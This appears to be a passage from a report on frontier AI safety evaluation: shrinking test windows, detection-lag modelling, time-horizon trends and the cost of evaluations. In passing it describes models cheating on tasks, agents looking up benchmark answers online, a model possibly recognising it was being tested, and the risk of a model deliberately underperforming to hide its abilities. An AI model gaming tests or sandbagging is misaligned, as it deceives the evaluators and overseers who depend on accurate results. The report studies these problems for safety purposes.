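| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | First checkpoint 12 days before release | Not stated |
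| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Not stated in full |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | SecureBio | Not stated in its summary | Not stated in its summary |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days (6 calendar days) | Not stated |

Red teamers are people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. The dates for GPT-5.5 come from SecureBio's report, and those for Astra come from NPR's account of a SecureBio disclosure. The rows up to Claude Opus 4.6 rest mainly on miclchen's AI-assisted list, which quotes system cards and evaluators' reports, so exact figures are worth checking against the originals.

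OpenAI's figure of 15 days for o3 and o4-mini matches METR's figure of three weeks if OpenAI was counting business days. A reader who took the 15 days as calendar days would think METR had about a week less than it reported.

Much of the apparent fall in the table from months to days could come from changes in which evaluators published their dates, since the table has no figure for METR after 2025 and none for SecureBio before 2026. Two comparisons are fairer because the evaluator and the developer stay the same. AISI tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days and then had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight calendar days, six of them weekdays, and Astra for four working days. The window got shorter in both cases, but two pairs are weak evidence of a general trend.

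Companies also released many models after outside tests whose length nobody has published. For example, OpenAI described the tests that SecureBio and the security company Irregular ran on Astra, but didn't give the dates when they had access. These test windows could be longer or shorter than the ones in the table.

### Where 20 business days comes from

Two documents recommend a test window of at least 20 business days, which is four weeks if there are no holidays. The EU Code of Practice calls this "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published the AEF-1 standard in 2025. The standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and states that at least 20 business days are often necessary for "substantially novel systems".

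These are less strict than a legal minimum. AEF-1, which several evaluators have adopted voluntarily, allows a shorter test for a minor update. The Code also allows exceptions, although Charnock and colleagues say at one point that it requires the 20 days. They recommend that developers give outside evaluators at least 20 days, even those with basic access and little information about the model, and more than 20 days for the deepest access.

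Charnock and colleagues argue for a long window because short ones rarely leave time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. They expect the extra time to uncover more hidden capabilities and to make outsiders more willing to trust a developer's safety claims.

This argument assumes that the number of staff stays the same, so that a longer window means more hours of expert work. If the evaluator has only two people free for a week, another three weeks of access will do less good. The paper also bases its argument on a review of existing practice, not on an experiment in which evaluators tested the same model for five days and for 20, so it doesn't show how much more they would find in 20 days.

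AISI's planning figures for staged testing give some independent support. The first tier consists of light tests and takes a few days. The second involves more manual work and takes one to two weeks, and the third can take several weeks. Testing might take two or three weeks for a model that needed only the first two tiers, and would probably take more than 20 business days for one that needed all three. AISI described the tiers as a work in progress and didn't know how reliably a reassuring result on a light test predicts the result of a heavier one.

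Longer windows add to the cost of supervision and may delay the release. The model may also change so much during the four weeks that the evaluators test a different version from the one the public gets. This problem is serious, but evaluators can manage it by doing the slow work on an early checkpoint and repeating the main tests on a late one. SecureBio had two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 and ran its knowledge tests on the newer one.

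Hardly any recent window in the table meets the guideline. METR's access to GPT-5 began 20 weekdays before release, but the public record doesn't show whether it lasted until the release. Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. GPT-4o's red teamers may be an exception, if they had access for most of the two and a half months before its release.

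### What hurried evaluators said

Apollo Research reacted most strongly. It received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February, so Apollo had at most eight weekdays with the second checkpoint before release day, and it has indicated that it had less time than the dates suggest. It expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop. According to the passage of Anthropic's system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo decided "to not provide any formal assessment" at that stage.

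This was probably the right decision, since nobody can mistake a missing assessment for a clean result. But as a result, Anthropic released the model without a formal assessment from Apollo.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo raised the concern that the model might have recognised them as tests. Checking whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests takes time and further experiments. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with the model. Anthropic acknowledged the "fairly short notice" and "very rapid turnaround".

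METR qualified its published results by stating how long the work took. The work on o3 and o4-mini was "conducted over only three weeks", and most of the work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet took place in a single week. SecureBio reported that it hadn't systematically tested whether users could get around GPT-5.5's safeguards and that it was uncertain whether they would hold against a highly motivated user.

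By the summer of 2026, some testers were telling Axios that they had days to test models, down from weeks. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and that he expects this to get worse. Evaluators can use that notice to prepare, but they can't test the model until they have access to it.

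Several people blame the evaluators' weak position for short test windows. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. He thinks this leads to short windows and limited access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and that the law should require outside evaluations and say how extensive they must be. Evaluators' public complaints may understate the problem, since an evaluator that complains too strongly might lose its access.

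However, a short window doesn't prove that an evaluator missed a danger, and none of these evaluators has shown that more time would have revealed one. The developer and other outside groups may also have tested the same model for much longer. And evaluators can learn a lot in a short test. In eight days, SecureBio showed that GPT-5.5 scored above human experts on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests.

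Sometimes an evaluator needs a version of the model that refuses less, rather than more time. GPT-5.5 refused so many of SecureBio's protein-design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest, and another week with the same version might not have helped much. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio had a variant without trained refusals. That variant reliably found a way past a commercial system that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences, though the method would be inconvenient in practice. The version with safeguards refused the task outright, so SecureBio couldn't have measured the skill with that version, however long the test window was.

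A brief test may also raise a question that it can't settle. On a harder version of the screening task, a variant of Astra without trained refusals gave the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full credit for both its strategy and its success. SecureBio's experts had doubts about the method's efficiency and reliability, and it was still unclear whether the method would work in practice when OpenAI released Astra.

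### The Financial Times report of 2025

Short test windows were already drawing complaints in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days with its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester from the report, who called the change "reckless" and said that this was a time for more caution.

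The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had run certain demanding tests only on older, less capable models. In these tests, specialists fine-tune a model on custom data to see how much it could help with something like a biological weapon. A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the finished models.

OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reports in *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

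The reply is convincing for running and marking tests. Automation speeds up both, and an AI company can do more of each in a week than in 2023. The reply is less convincing on the complaint about fine-tuning, because fine-tuning tests need custom data and outside experts. AISI, which uses automated tests heavily, warned against basing strong claims on them alone.

The comparison in the headlines was also rough. METR reported three weeks of work on o3 and o4-mini, the models OpenAI was about to release, so not every tester had only "days". GPT-4's six months covered the whole period of testing rather than one evaluator's access. The report is best read as evidence that some people inside and around OpenAI thought in 2025 that testing had become too hurried. Later test windows give a better picture of current practice.

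### A 20-day plan cut to five days

Suppose an outside evaluator has 80 hacking tasks and the developer allows 200 runs a day. The evaluator plans for 20 business days of testing, then learns it will get five. The durations below are invented, but the steps follow the order described earlier.

| Step | 20-day plan | Five-day plan | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access and checking the model | 2 days | Half a day | Careful checks that the filters are off and the tools work |
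| Adapting the tests | 3 days | None | Any test designed for this model |
| Elicitation | 4 days | Half a day | Fine-tuning and custom tools, leaving only standard prompts |
| Repeated runs | 4 days | 2 days | Half of the attempts |
| Reading transcripts | 2 days | 1 day | Every run that automated marking doesn't flag |
| Reporting | 2 days | 1 day | A second reviewer and most of the developer's time to respond |
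| Fixing and retesting | 3 days | None | All of it |

The long plan allows 800 runs, or ten attempts at each task, and the short plan allows half as many. If the model can do a task one time in five and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once 89% of the time in ten attempts and 67% of the time in five. These figures assume that the evaluator elicits the skill equally well in both plans, which is unlikely with half a day to do it.

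The last row may matter most. In the short plan, the report arrives at the end of the fifth day, when the window closes. If the report identifies a problem, the developer can postpone the release or go ahead with a known problem, but it can't fix the problem and have the evaluator check the fix before the planned release date.

More compute won't fix the short plan. If the developer doubles the cap to 400 runs a day, the evaluator gets back its ten attempts but nothing else it lost. More compute also does little to shorten the long plan. Only four of its 20 days are spent on runs, so if the cap rises by a factor of *k*, the plan takes 16 + 4/*k* days. Doubling the cap shortens it to 18 days, and no cap can bring it below 16.

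Preparation saves more time, cutting the 20 days to 15 if the evaluator settles its access and adapts its tests to the previous model before the window opens. Doubling the cap as well cuts that to 13. If the evaluator also had twice as many staff, elicitation might take two days and reading one, so roughly the same work would fit in ten days. This is optimistic, because two teams working side by side can't build on each other's discoveries as easily as one team working twice as long can build on its own. Even so, it suggests that a developer could shorten the window without losing much if it gave early notice, raised the cap and used a well-staffed evaluator.

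If the evaluator has only five days, it should probably run fewer tasks and test each more thoroughly. If it chose 20 of its 80 tasks from the area where the model seems most dangerous, 400 runs would allow 20 attempts at each, and the half-day of elicitation would need to cover only one kind of attack. SecureBio similarly narrowed its assessment of Astra. The report should then list the 60 tasks the evaluator didn't run, so that the developer doesn't treat them as passed.

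## Estimating how late a dangerous capability would be noticed

Detection lag is the time between a model crossing a danger threshold and a test showing that it has. In the nine-month schedule above, every test was perfect, so the lag came entirely from when the tests were run. Real tests also miss dangerous capabilities. A developer may test a dangerous model in March, find nothing, and discover the danger only when it tests a stronger version in September. A better test might have found the danger sooner, but running the same test in February wouldn't have.

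Researchers can't measure how late a dangerous capability is detected until they detect it, so before then they have to estimate the delay. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) provides one mathematical framework for doing this.

### From separate tests to one estimate

The framework puts danger on a single scale from 0 to some maximum. On a scale for hacking, a low level might mean exploiting a known flaw in one program, and a high level might mean taking over a well-defended network without help. Each AI model has a true level, which the testers don't know. They have tests aimed at different levels, and if a model passes one, they conclude that it is at least that dangerous, so their estimate is the highest level at which it passes.

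The detection rate, r(y), describes how good the tests are at level y. If a model has reached a narrow band of the scale around y, the chance that tests covering that band detect it is about r(y) times the band's width. At a rate of 0.5, tests covering a tenth of a level would detect such a model about 5% of the time. Tests aimed above the model's true level never detect anything, because the framework has no false alarms.

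The estimate can be as low as some level x only if the tests miss at every level between x and the true level. To find the probability of that, divide this part of the scale into narrow bands and multiply together the chances of a miss in each one. As the bands get narrower, the product approaches

F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du),

where the integral runs from x to the true level. F(x) is the probability that the estimate is x or lower. If the detection rate is the same everywhere, say k, the integral is just k times the distance between x and the true level.

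The bias is the average estimate minus the true level. If the detection rate is a constant k, the bias soon settles at about −1/k, so doubling the rate halves the bias. Bova and colleagues call the bias positive, but it is negative under their formula, because tests without false alarms can only underestimate the true level.

The other two measures concern a danger threshold. When a model crosses the threshold, the tests just above it can detect the crossing. Tests at higher levels can detect it later, as models become more dangerous. The chance of a miss is the probability that none of these tests, up to the top of the scale, detects the crossing. The expected lag is the average amount of progress between the crossing and its detection, excluding crossings that are never detected.

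Bova and colleagues also assume that an unchanged test gives the same result on the next model. New information therefore comes only from new tests or from harder ones that the model has just become able to pass.

### A threshold halfway up the scale

In Bova and colleagues' main example, danger is scored from 0 to 10 and rises by one level per time step, and the threshold is at 5. A strong tester has four times the detection rate of a weak one. They report an expected lag of 0.5 steps for the strong tester and 1.5 for the weak one, which misses the crossing altogether slightly less than 10% of the time. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 fit these figures. At a rate of 0.5, the weak tester's chance of a miss is exp(−0.5 × 5), or 8%, and its expected lag is 1.55 steps.

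Bova and colleagues then cut the detection rate to 0.1 for everything above level 6, as if the testers had lacked the resources to build harder tests. The weak tester now has only one reasonably covered level above the threshold. Its chance of a miss rises to exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), or about 41%, close to the 40% in their paper.

| Tester | Detection rate | Chance of a miss | Expected lag, misses left out | Average lag if a miss counts as 5 steps |
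|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 throughout | Below 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weak | 0.5 throughout | 8% | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Strong, few hard tests | 2, then 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Weak, few hard tests | 0.5, then 0.1 above level 6 | 41% | 1.27 | 2.79 |

The last column is an addition to the published example, because the expected lag is misleading on its own. When the weak tester loses its harder tests, its expected lag falls from 1.55 steps to 1.27 because many late detections become misses, which the expected lag leaves out. Anyone who quotes a detection lag should also give the chance of a miss.

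Bova and colleagues also tried the reverse, with hardly any testing below level 6 and much more above it. If the testing rate above level 6 is high, the testers still detect nearly every crossing, but about one step later than with even testing. Until then, their estimate is far too low. If the threshold lies in the thinly tested range, both testers miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers.

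### Running tests late and building them late

In the same framework, postponing tests delays detection more for the strong tester than for the weak one. Suppose both testers with even coverage wait until one step after the crossing and then run all their tests at once. The strong tester's average lag rises from 0.50 steps to 1.07, because it would probably have caught the model during that step. The weak tester's average, counting a miss as five steps, rises only from 1.84 to 2.05, because it would probably have found nothing in that step anyway.

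So postponing a good test delays detection more than postponing a bad one. The weak tester would notice the capability about 0.2 steps sooner if it didn't wait, but about 1.3 steps sooner if it raised its detection rate to 2.

The delay is measured in steps of AI progress, so it depends on what the developer does before the tests are finished. The danger keeps rising if the developer keeps training stronger versions, but if it stops development until the tests are finished, the true level stays the same and the wait adds no steps. Postponing only the release doesn't have this effect, because training can continue.

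Bova and colleagues point out that a developer that starts building tests late has to spend more in less time to reach the same detection rate. It also knows less about how fast the danger is rising, so it is more likely to build tests for the wrong levels. In one of their simulations, generous early funding keeps the estimates accurate for a while. Competition then reduces spending on new tests, AI models advance beyond what the old tests can measure, and a large bias appears just past the threshold. The failure would be harder to anticipate because the testers' earlier estimates had been accurate.

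### When the budget doesn't cover the hardest tasks

How testers turn results into an estimate also affects the lag. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulated AI models improving from 2025 to 2030 and tested them with budgets of different sizes. The simulation used data from METR's original time-horizon study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. A full evaluation included tasks the model would complete between 10% and 90% of the time. If the budget was too small, the simulated testers dropped the hardest tasks first because those cost the most.

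Bova compared two ways of deciding whether a model had reached a time horizon of 2^20 seconds, or about 291 hours. The first was METR's usual method, which reads the time horizon off a fitted logistic curve. The second was a weighted sum of success rates that counts harder tasks more, which Bova considers an extension of usual practice. METR's method detected promptly that a model had reached the threshold, even after large budget cuts. The weighted score worked well only with close to the full budget. With smaller budgets it detected this late, and it became increasingly likely to miss it entirely as the budget shrank.

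An invented example shows why. A test has tasks of 1, 4, 16 and 64 hours, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. A model succeeds at them 90%, 75%, 50% and 25% of the time, so it scores 0.9 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.9 points and has a time horizon of 16 hours. The developer's danger threshold is also 4.9 points.

If the developer drops the 64-hour tasks to save money, the same model scores 3.9 and appears safe, although a curve fitted to the 1-, 4- and 16-hour tasks still crosses 50% at 16 hours. The model's time horizon would have to reach about 53 hours before it scored 4.9 on the remaining tasks, which would take another seven months at one doubling every four months. If the developer also dropped the 16-hour tasks, no model could reach the threshold, because the maximum score would be 3.

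This is a good reason to prefer METR's method, but Bova's simulation also gave it an advantage. The simulated models followed exactly the kind of curve that the method fits, and they all had the same slope, although slopes vary considerably in the real data.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For shorter and longer tasks, the relationship was close to a straight line. This supports METR's method within the range of its tasks, but doesn't show how far beyond the longest task a developer can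 safely extend the curve.

### What the framework leaves out

Bova and colleagues chose their numbers purely for illustration. They also explain that detection rates are difficult to infer from published evaluations, so nobody knows whether today's testers are more like the strong tester or the weak one. The framework can compare schedules and budgets, but it can't predict when a particular company would notice a particular danger.

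A single scale also works poorly for abilities that develop unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. A developer could use a separate scale for each danger. But Bova and colleagues think the greatest risks come from models that combine several dangerous abilities, and a model could be below the threshold on every scale and still be dangerous.

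False alarms distort this kind of estimate more than they distort an average, because the testers take the highest level that the model passes. One faulty test at a high level can make the estimate far too high, and later results won't lower it. When METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, it found many cases of cheating, which can make a model appear to have a skill it lacks. A company under deadline pressure may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real warning as a false alarm, in which case even a short detection lag doesn't help.

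The most serious omission is the possibility that a model underperforms on purpose. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model hides its ability in every test. The strong tester's chance of a miss then rises from less than 0.01% to 10%, and adding more tests of the same kind won't reduce it. The testers need other evidence about whether the model is trying. METR's review of GPT-5 provided such evidence, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically.

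### Turning days into capability

To interpret a lag of 1.5 steps, a developer needs to know how long a step takes. Time horizons give a rough conversion from days to capability. If they double every D days, they grow by a factor of 2^(d/D) during a delay of d days.

In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the trend before METR's November update.

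| Delay | Growth if the doubling time is 196 days | If it is four months | If it is 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.05 times | 1.08 times | 1.12 times |
| 60 days | 1.24 times | 1.41 times | 1.60 times |
| 180 days | 1.89 times | 2.78 times | 4.06 times |

A developer whose best model had a time horizon of 10 hours could therefore expect to reach 12 to 16 hours during a 60-day delay. During a two-week delay, as in the GPT-5 example, the time horizon would grow by only 5% to 12%. Over such a short period, the main danger is that people are using an untested model or could steal it, not that its successor will be much more capable.

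The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes a human. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the doubling time is four months, this error would shift the estimated date when a model crosses a threshold by almost five months. Developers should therefore act before a model reaches the threshold.

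The pace may also be increasing. METR spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the estimate very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR had found most useful. If the estimate is right, as much progress now happens during a 60-day delay at Anthropic as happened during a 120-day delay before.

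The commentator thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this acceleration is visible only in data that include unreleased models. If so, someone who tested only public models would notice a danger later and underestimate how fast it was approaching.

Progress may be slower on real work than on benchmarks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmark time horizons greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures support part of this. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

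A logistic curve drawn through those two points for each month gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. These are far below the benchmark figures, but they still imply a doubling about every five months. At an 80% success rate, the same curves give about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, which agrees with Naam's claim of much slower growth at that standard. All these figures are rough because each curve is based on only two points.

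The relevant trend depends on the danger. An attacker who can try hundreds of times only needs the model to succeed occasionally, so the faster trend is the better guide. A long operation that must be completed without a mistake would require a much more reliable model, and testers might have longer to notice the capability developing.

### METR's shortage of long tasks

A developer can use time horizons to track danger only if it has tasks long enough to challenge its models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described its expanded set of tasks as "now nearly saturated". Since 8 May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

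This resembles the example in which good testing stops just above the threshold. Models with time horizons of 20 hours and 100 hours may both complete nearly every task, so METR can't reliably tell them apart. Bova's simulated threshold of 291 hours is about 18 times METR's limit, so METR could not have used its tasks to tell reliably whether a real model had crossed it.

METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November, 196 days after the warning. During that time, time horizons would have doubled at the slowest of the three rates in the table and grown more than fourfold at the fastest. Measurement is still difficult with the longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these AI R&D capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, AI models designed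 evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs themselves. According to Newsroom America, they considered none of them useful. Scoring this kind of work takes expert time, which automatically marked tasks don't require.

Even with suitable tasks, METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model. It runs the model on each task six times, or about 1,000 runs in all. In theory this takes about a day, but breakdowns, checks for cheating and human review add to that. METR also lacks the capacity to measure every model. It lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

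### Academic studies are further behind

Many officials and professionals can't test models themselves and depend on published research. In *Frontier Lag* (posted in May 2026 and revised in September), Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far this research trails the models on the market. They searched a database of academic work and found 112,303 papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. An AI model read the titles and abstracts and identified 18,574 that evaluated language models, in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education.

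For each paper with enough data, Gringras and Salahshoor compared the best model it tested with the best model publicly available at the time of the test. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best available. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points, so at that pace the gap represents about a year of progress. The gap widened by 4.07 points with each year of publication.

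The gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, and only 18.4% of the papers with usable full text gave a date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication. Assuming 365 days instead lowered the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers in the comparison that stated a date, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about four months of progress. Researchers who record the date may also be more careful to use recent models, so the gap could be larger for the rest.

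Nearly 1,000 papers from 2025 and early 2026 appear to have tested nothing better than GPT-3.5, although many said only that they used "ChatGPT".

These gaps don't include the wait for publication. If publication takes another six months, a government relying on academic studies would be roughly 10 to 18 months behind the best public models, and further behind unreleased ones. However, the audit measures how old the evidence is, not how late anyone noticed a danger. Most of the papers test useful professional skills, and a newer model might have failed the same tests.

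### How long a warning stays useful

If one company has the only model with a dangerous capability, it can restrict access while others prepare. Those restrictions no longer keep the capability out of reach once another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The open-model gap is the time it takes for a model with published weights to catch up. The time available to respond is that gap minus the detection lag.

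Suppose open models cross the threshold three steps after the first closed model. With even coverage, the strong tester detects the closed model's crossing before then 99.8% of the time, and the weak tester 78% of the time. If both have few tests above level 6, the figures fall to 89% and 50%.

If each step takes three months, the open models arrive after nine months. When the weak tester with even coverage detects the crossing at all, it takes 4.7 months on average, which leaves a little over four months to strengthen defences such as network security or the screening of DNA orders. Both the nine-month gap and the step length are invented, and a shorter gap would leave less time.

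If open models were only one step behind, the strong tester would have an 86% chance of detecting the crossing in time, and the weak tester 39%. Good tests above level 6 would not change either figure, because no model would reach those tests before the open models arrived. A developer that expects open models to catch up this fast should therefore next spend money on better tests just above the threshold.

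## Estimating what a test costs now and after a wait

Better tests cost more, but a developer on a tight budget may not save much by waiting until AI gets cheaper to run. Running the model is only part of the cost, and the model the developer tests later may cost far more to run than the one it would have tested now.

### What the money pays for

A test's cost has six main parts: model use, repeated runs, grading, building the tasks, human comparison runs and staff.

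The best public cost figures are for using models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of AI agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps. The researchers ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average.

Costs vary widely around that average. The EvalEval Coalition's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices from this leaderboard and other sources. One run of a single agent on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829. Part of the difference comes from token prices, since a million output tokens cost $75 from Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scaffold also affects the cost. On a set of 300 web tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold cost $1,577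 and got 40% right, while GPT-5 with another cost $171 and got 42% right. Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs, so a tester can't assume that the most expensive setting will get the best results from a model.

Token counts are a poor predictor of the bill because an agent rereads its earlier work at each step, and providers charge much less for this stored text (cached input) than for new output. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down token use and cost for coding tasks at the Kimi K3 model's list prices. Output made up less than 4% of the tokens but at least half of the cost, while cached input made up 90% to 94% of the tokens and 27% to 38% of the cost. Halving the output would therefore save about a quarter of the bill but barely change the token count.

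Repeated runs multiply these costs. The leaderboard's $40,000 paid for one pass through each combination of model and benchmark, and EvalEval estimates that eight passes would cost about $320,000. Repeated passes show how consistently an agent succeeds, which one pass can't. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent's score can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% if it has to succeed in all eight. If the agent had an independent 60% chance on every task, it would pass that stricter test on only 0.6^8, or 1.7%, of tasks. The actual 25% suggests that the agent does some tasks reliably and others only occasionally. In a hacking test, repeated runs can distinguish a tool that always works against some targets from one that occasionally works against any of them.

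Precision is expensive too, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. Eight runs make the error about 2.8 times smaller than a single run does, and halving it takes four times as many runs.

Grading can cost more than the work being graded. PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and one run costs about $9,500. The agent, which uses OpenAI's o1 model, accounts for about $8,000 of that. Using a smaller model, o3-mini, to check the results against 8,316 criteria costs another $1,320. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $16,600, twice as much as the attempts. OpenAI also built a version of the test that costs about $4,200 but doesn't run the code.

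Building the tasks can cost more than either. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a well-known hacking benchmark, with serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would therefore cost $500,000 to $1 million before any model attempted a task. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save the money but let a model practise hacking outside a contained environment.

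To compare a model with human experts, testers need experts to attempt the same tasks. METR's RE-Bench has seven research-engineering tasks, each with a limit of eight hours on one to six high-end chips. Running a model once through all seven costs $140 to $840 in chip time at EvalEval's prices. For the human comparison, experts made 71 attempts, which took up to 568 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that work would cost up to $56,800, though METR doesn't have to repeat it for every model.

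EvalEval's totals cover model use, chips and grading, but not salaries. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI gives a broader estimate in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. He thinks thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year.

### Adding up a $100,000 test

The cost of testing one model is

F/m + nr(c + g) + S,

where F is the cost of building the tasks and running the human comparison, and m is the number of models that share it. There are n tasks with r attempts at each. An attempt costs c in model use and g in grading, and S is the cost of staff.

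With invented prices, a test of 80 hacking tasks might cost $100,000:

| Part | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and human comparison | $240,000 shared by 8 models | $30,000 |
| Model use | 80 tasks × 10 attempts × $50 | $40,000 |
| Grading | 800 attempts × $5 | $4,000 |
| Staff | 260 hours × $100 | $26,000 |

The number of models, m, is easy to get wrong because nobody knows how long a test will stay useful. If models can do nearly all the tasks after four releases instead of eight, each model's share of the first row doubles to $60,000. A test can also lose its value if models have seen the questions. Kapoor and colleagues found agents searching for a benchmark online instead of doing the task.

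$100,000 is a small sum for a frontier developer. EvalEval puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so even the $320,000 version of the leaderboard would cost less than 1% of that. Cost is a much bigger obstacle for outsiders. EvalEval reports that academics, journalists and government safety institutes now run out of money before they reach technical limits. It also reports that several groups often pay for the same test of the same model because nobody published the full results. If two groups split the cost of the $320,000 test, each would save $160,000 without dropping any tasks.

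### Which tests can be made shorter

Fixed question sets can often be cut sharply with little effect on the results. In 2022, Stanford researchers tested 30 models on HELM, a collection of 42 sets of questions and exercises, for roughly $100,000. Perlitz and colleagues later found they could use 100 to 200 times less computing and still rank the models in nearly the same order. EvalEval describes similar results for MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Researchers replaced its 14,000 questions with 100 and estimated the full score to within about 2%.

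This works because most questions do little to distinguish two models. If every model gets a question right, asking it wastes money, and if the same models tend to get the same 50 questions right, a few of the 50 are enough. Researchers use past answers to find the questions that separate strong models from weak ones. They can also test every model on a few questions and spend the rest of the budget on the models that score best.

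Agent tests start with far fewer tasks, often between 50 and 300, and each takes many steps. A tester can leave out whole tasks but can't tell from an agent's first few steps whether it would have finished. The result of a single attempt also varies more. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that past agents had completed 30% to 70% of the time, which cut the test's cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while preserving the ranking. These tasks are the most informative because the result of a task that agents complete with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The variance is 0.25 for a task completed half the time, but less than 0.05 for one completed 95% of the time.

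If the $40,000 leaderboard had been a fixed question set, the best methods might have cut its cost to $200–400. Because it tests agents, it would still cost $11,000–20,000. EvalEval found no general way to shorten tests in which the agent has to train a model, because the training is what is being tested.

These methods all aim to preserve the ranking of models, but a developer testing for dangerous capabilities usually wants to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, which a correct ranking doesn't show. Zhu (2026) encountered this problem while building a price index for AI in *The Price of Intelligence*. Removing six suspect benchmarks from the index's measure of capability left the ranking of 496 models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But it changed the distances between models enough to cut one estimate of the yearly fall in prices from 59% to 32%.

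Another drawback of Ndzomga's filter is that it removes tasks that past agents completed less than 30% of the time, which are the ones where a dangerous new skill would show up first. A developer could use the filter to choose which checkpoints need closer study, but should put the hardest tasks back before deciding that a model is safe.

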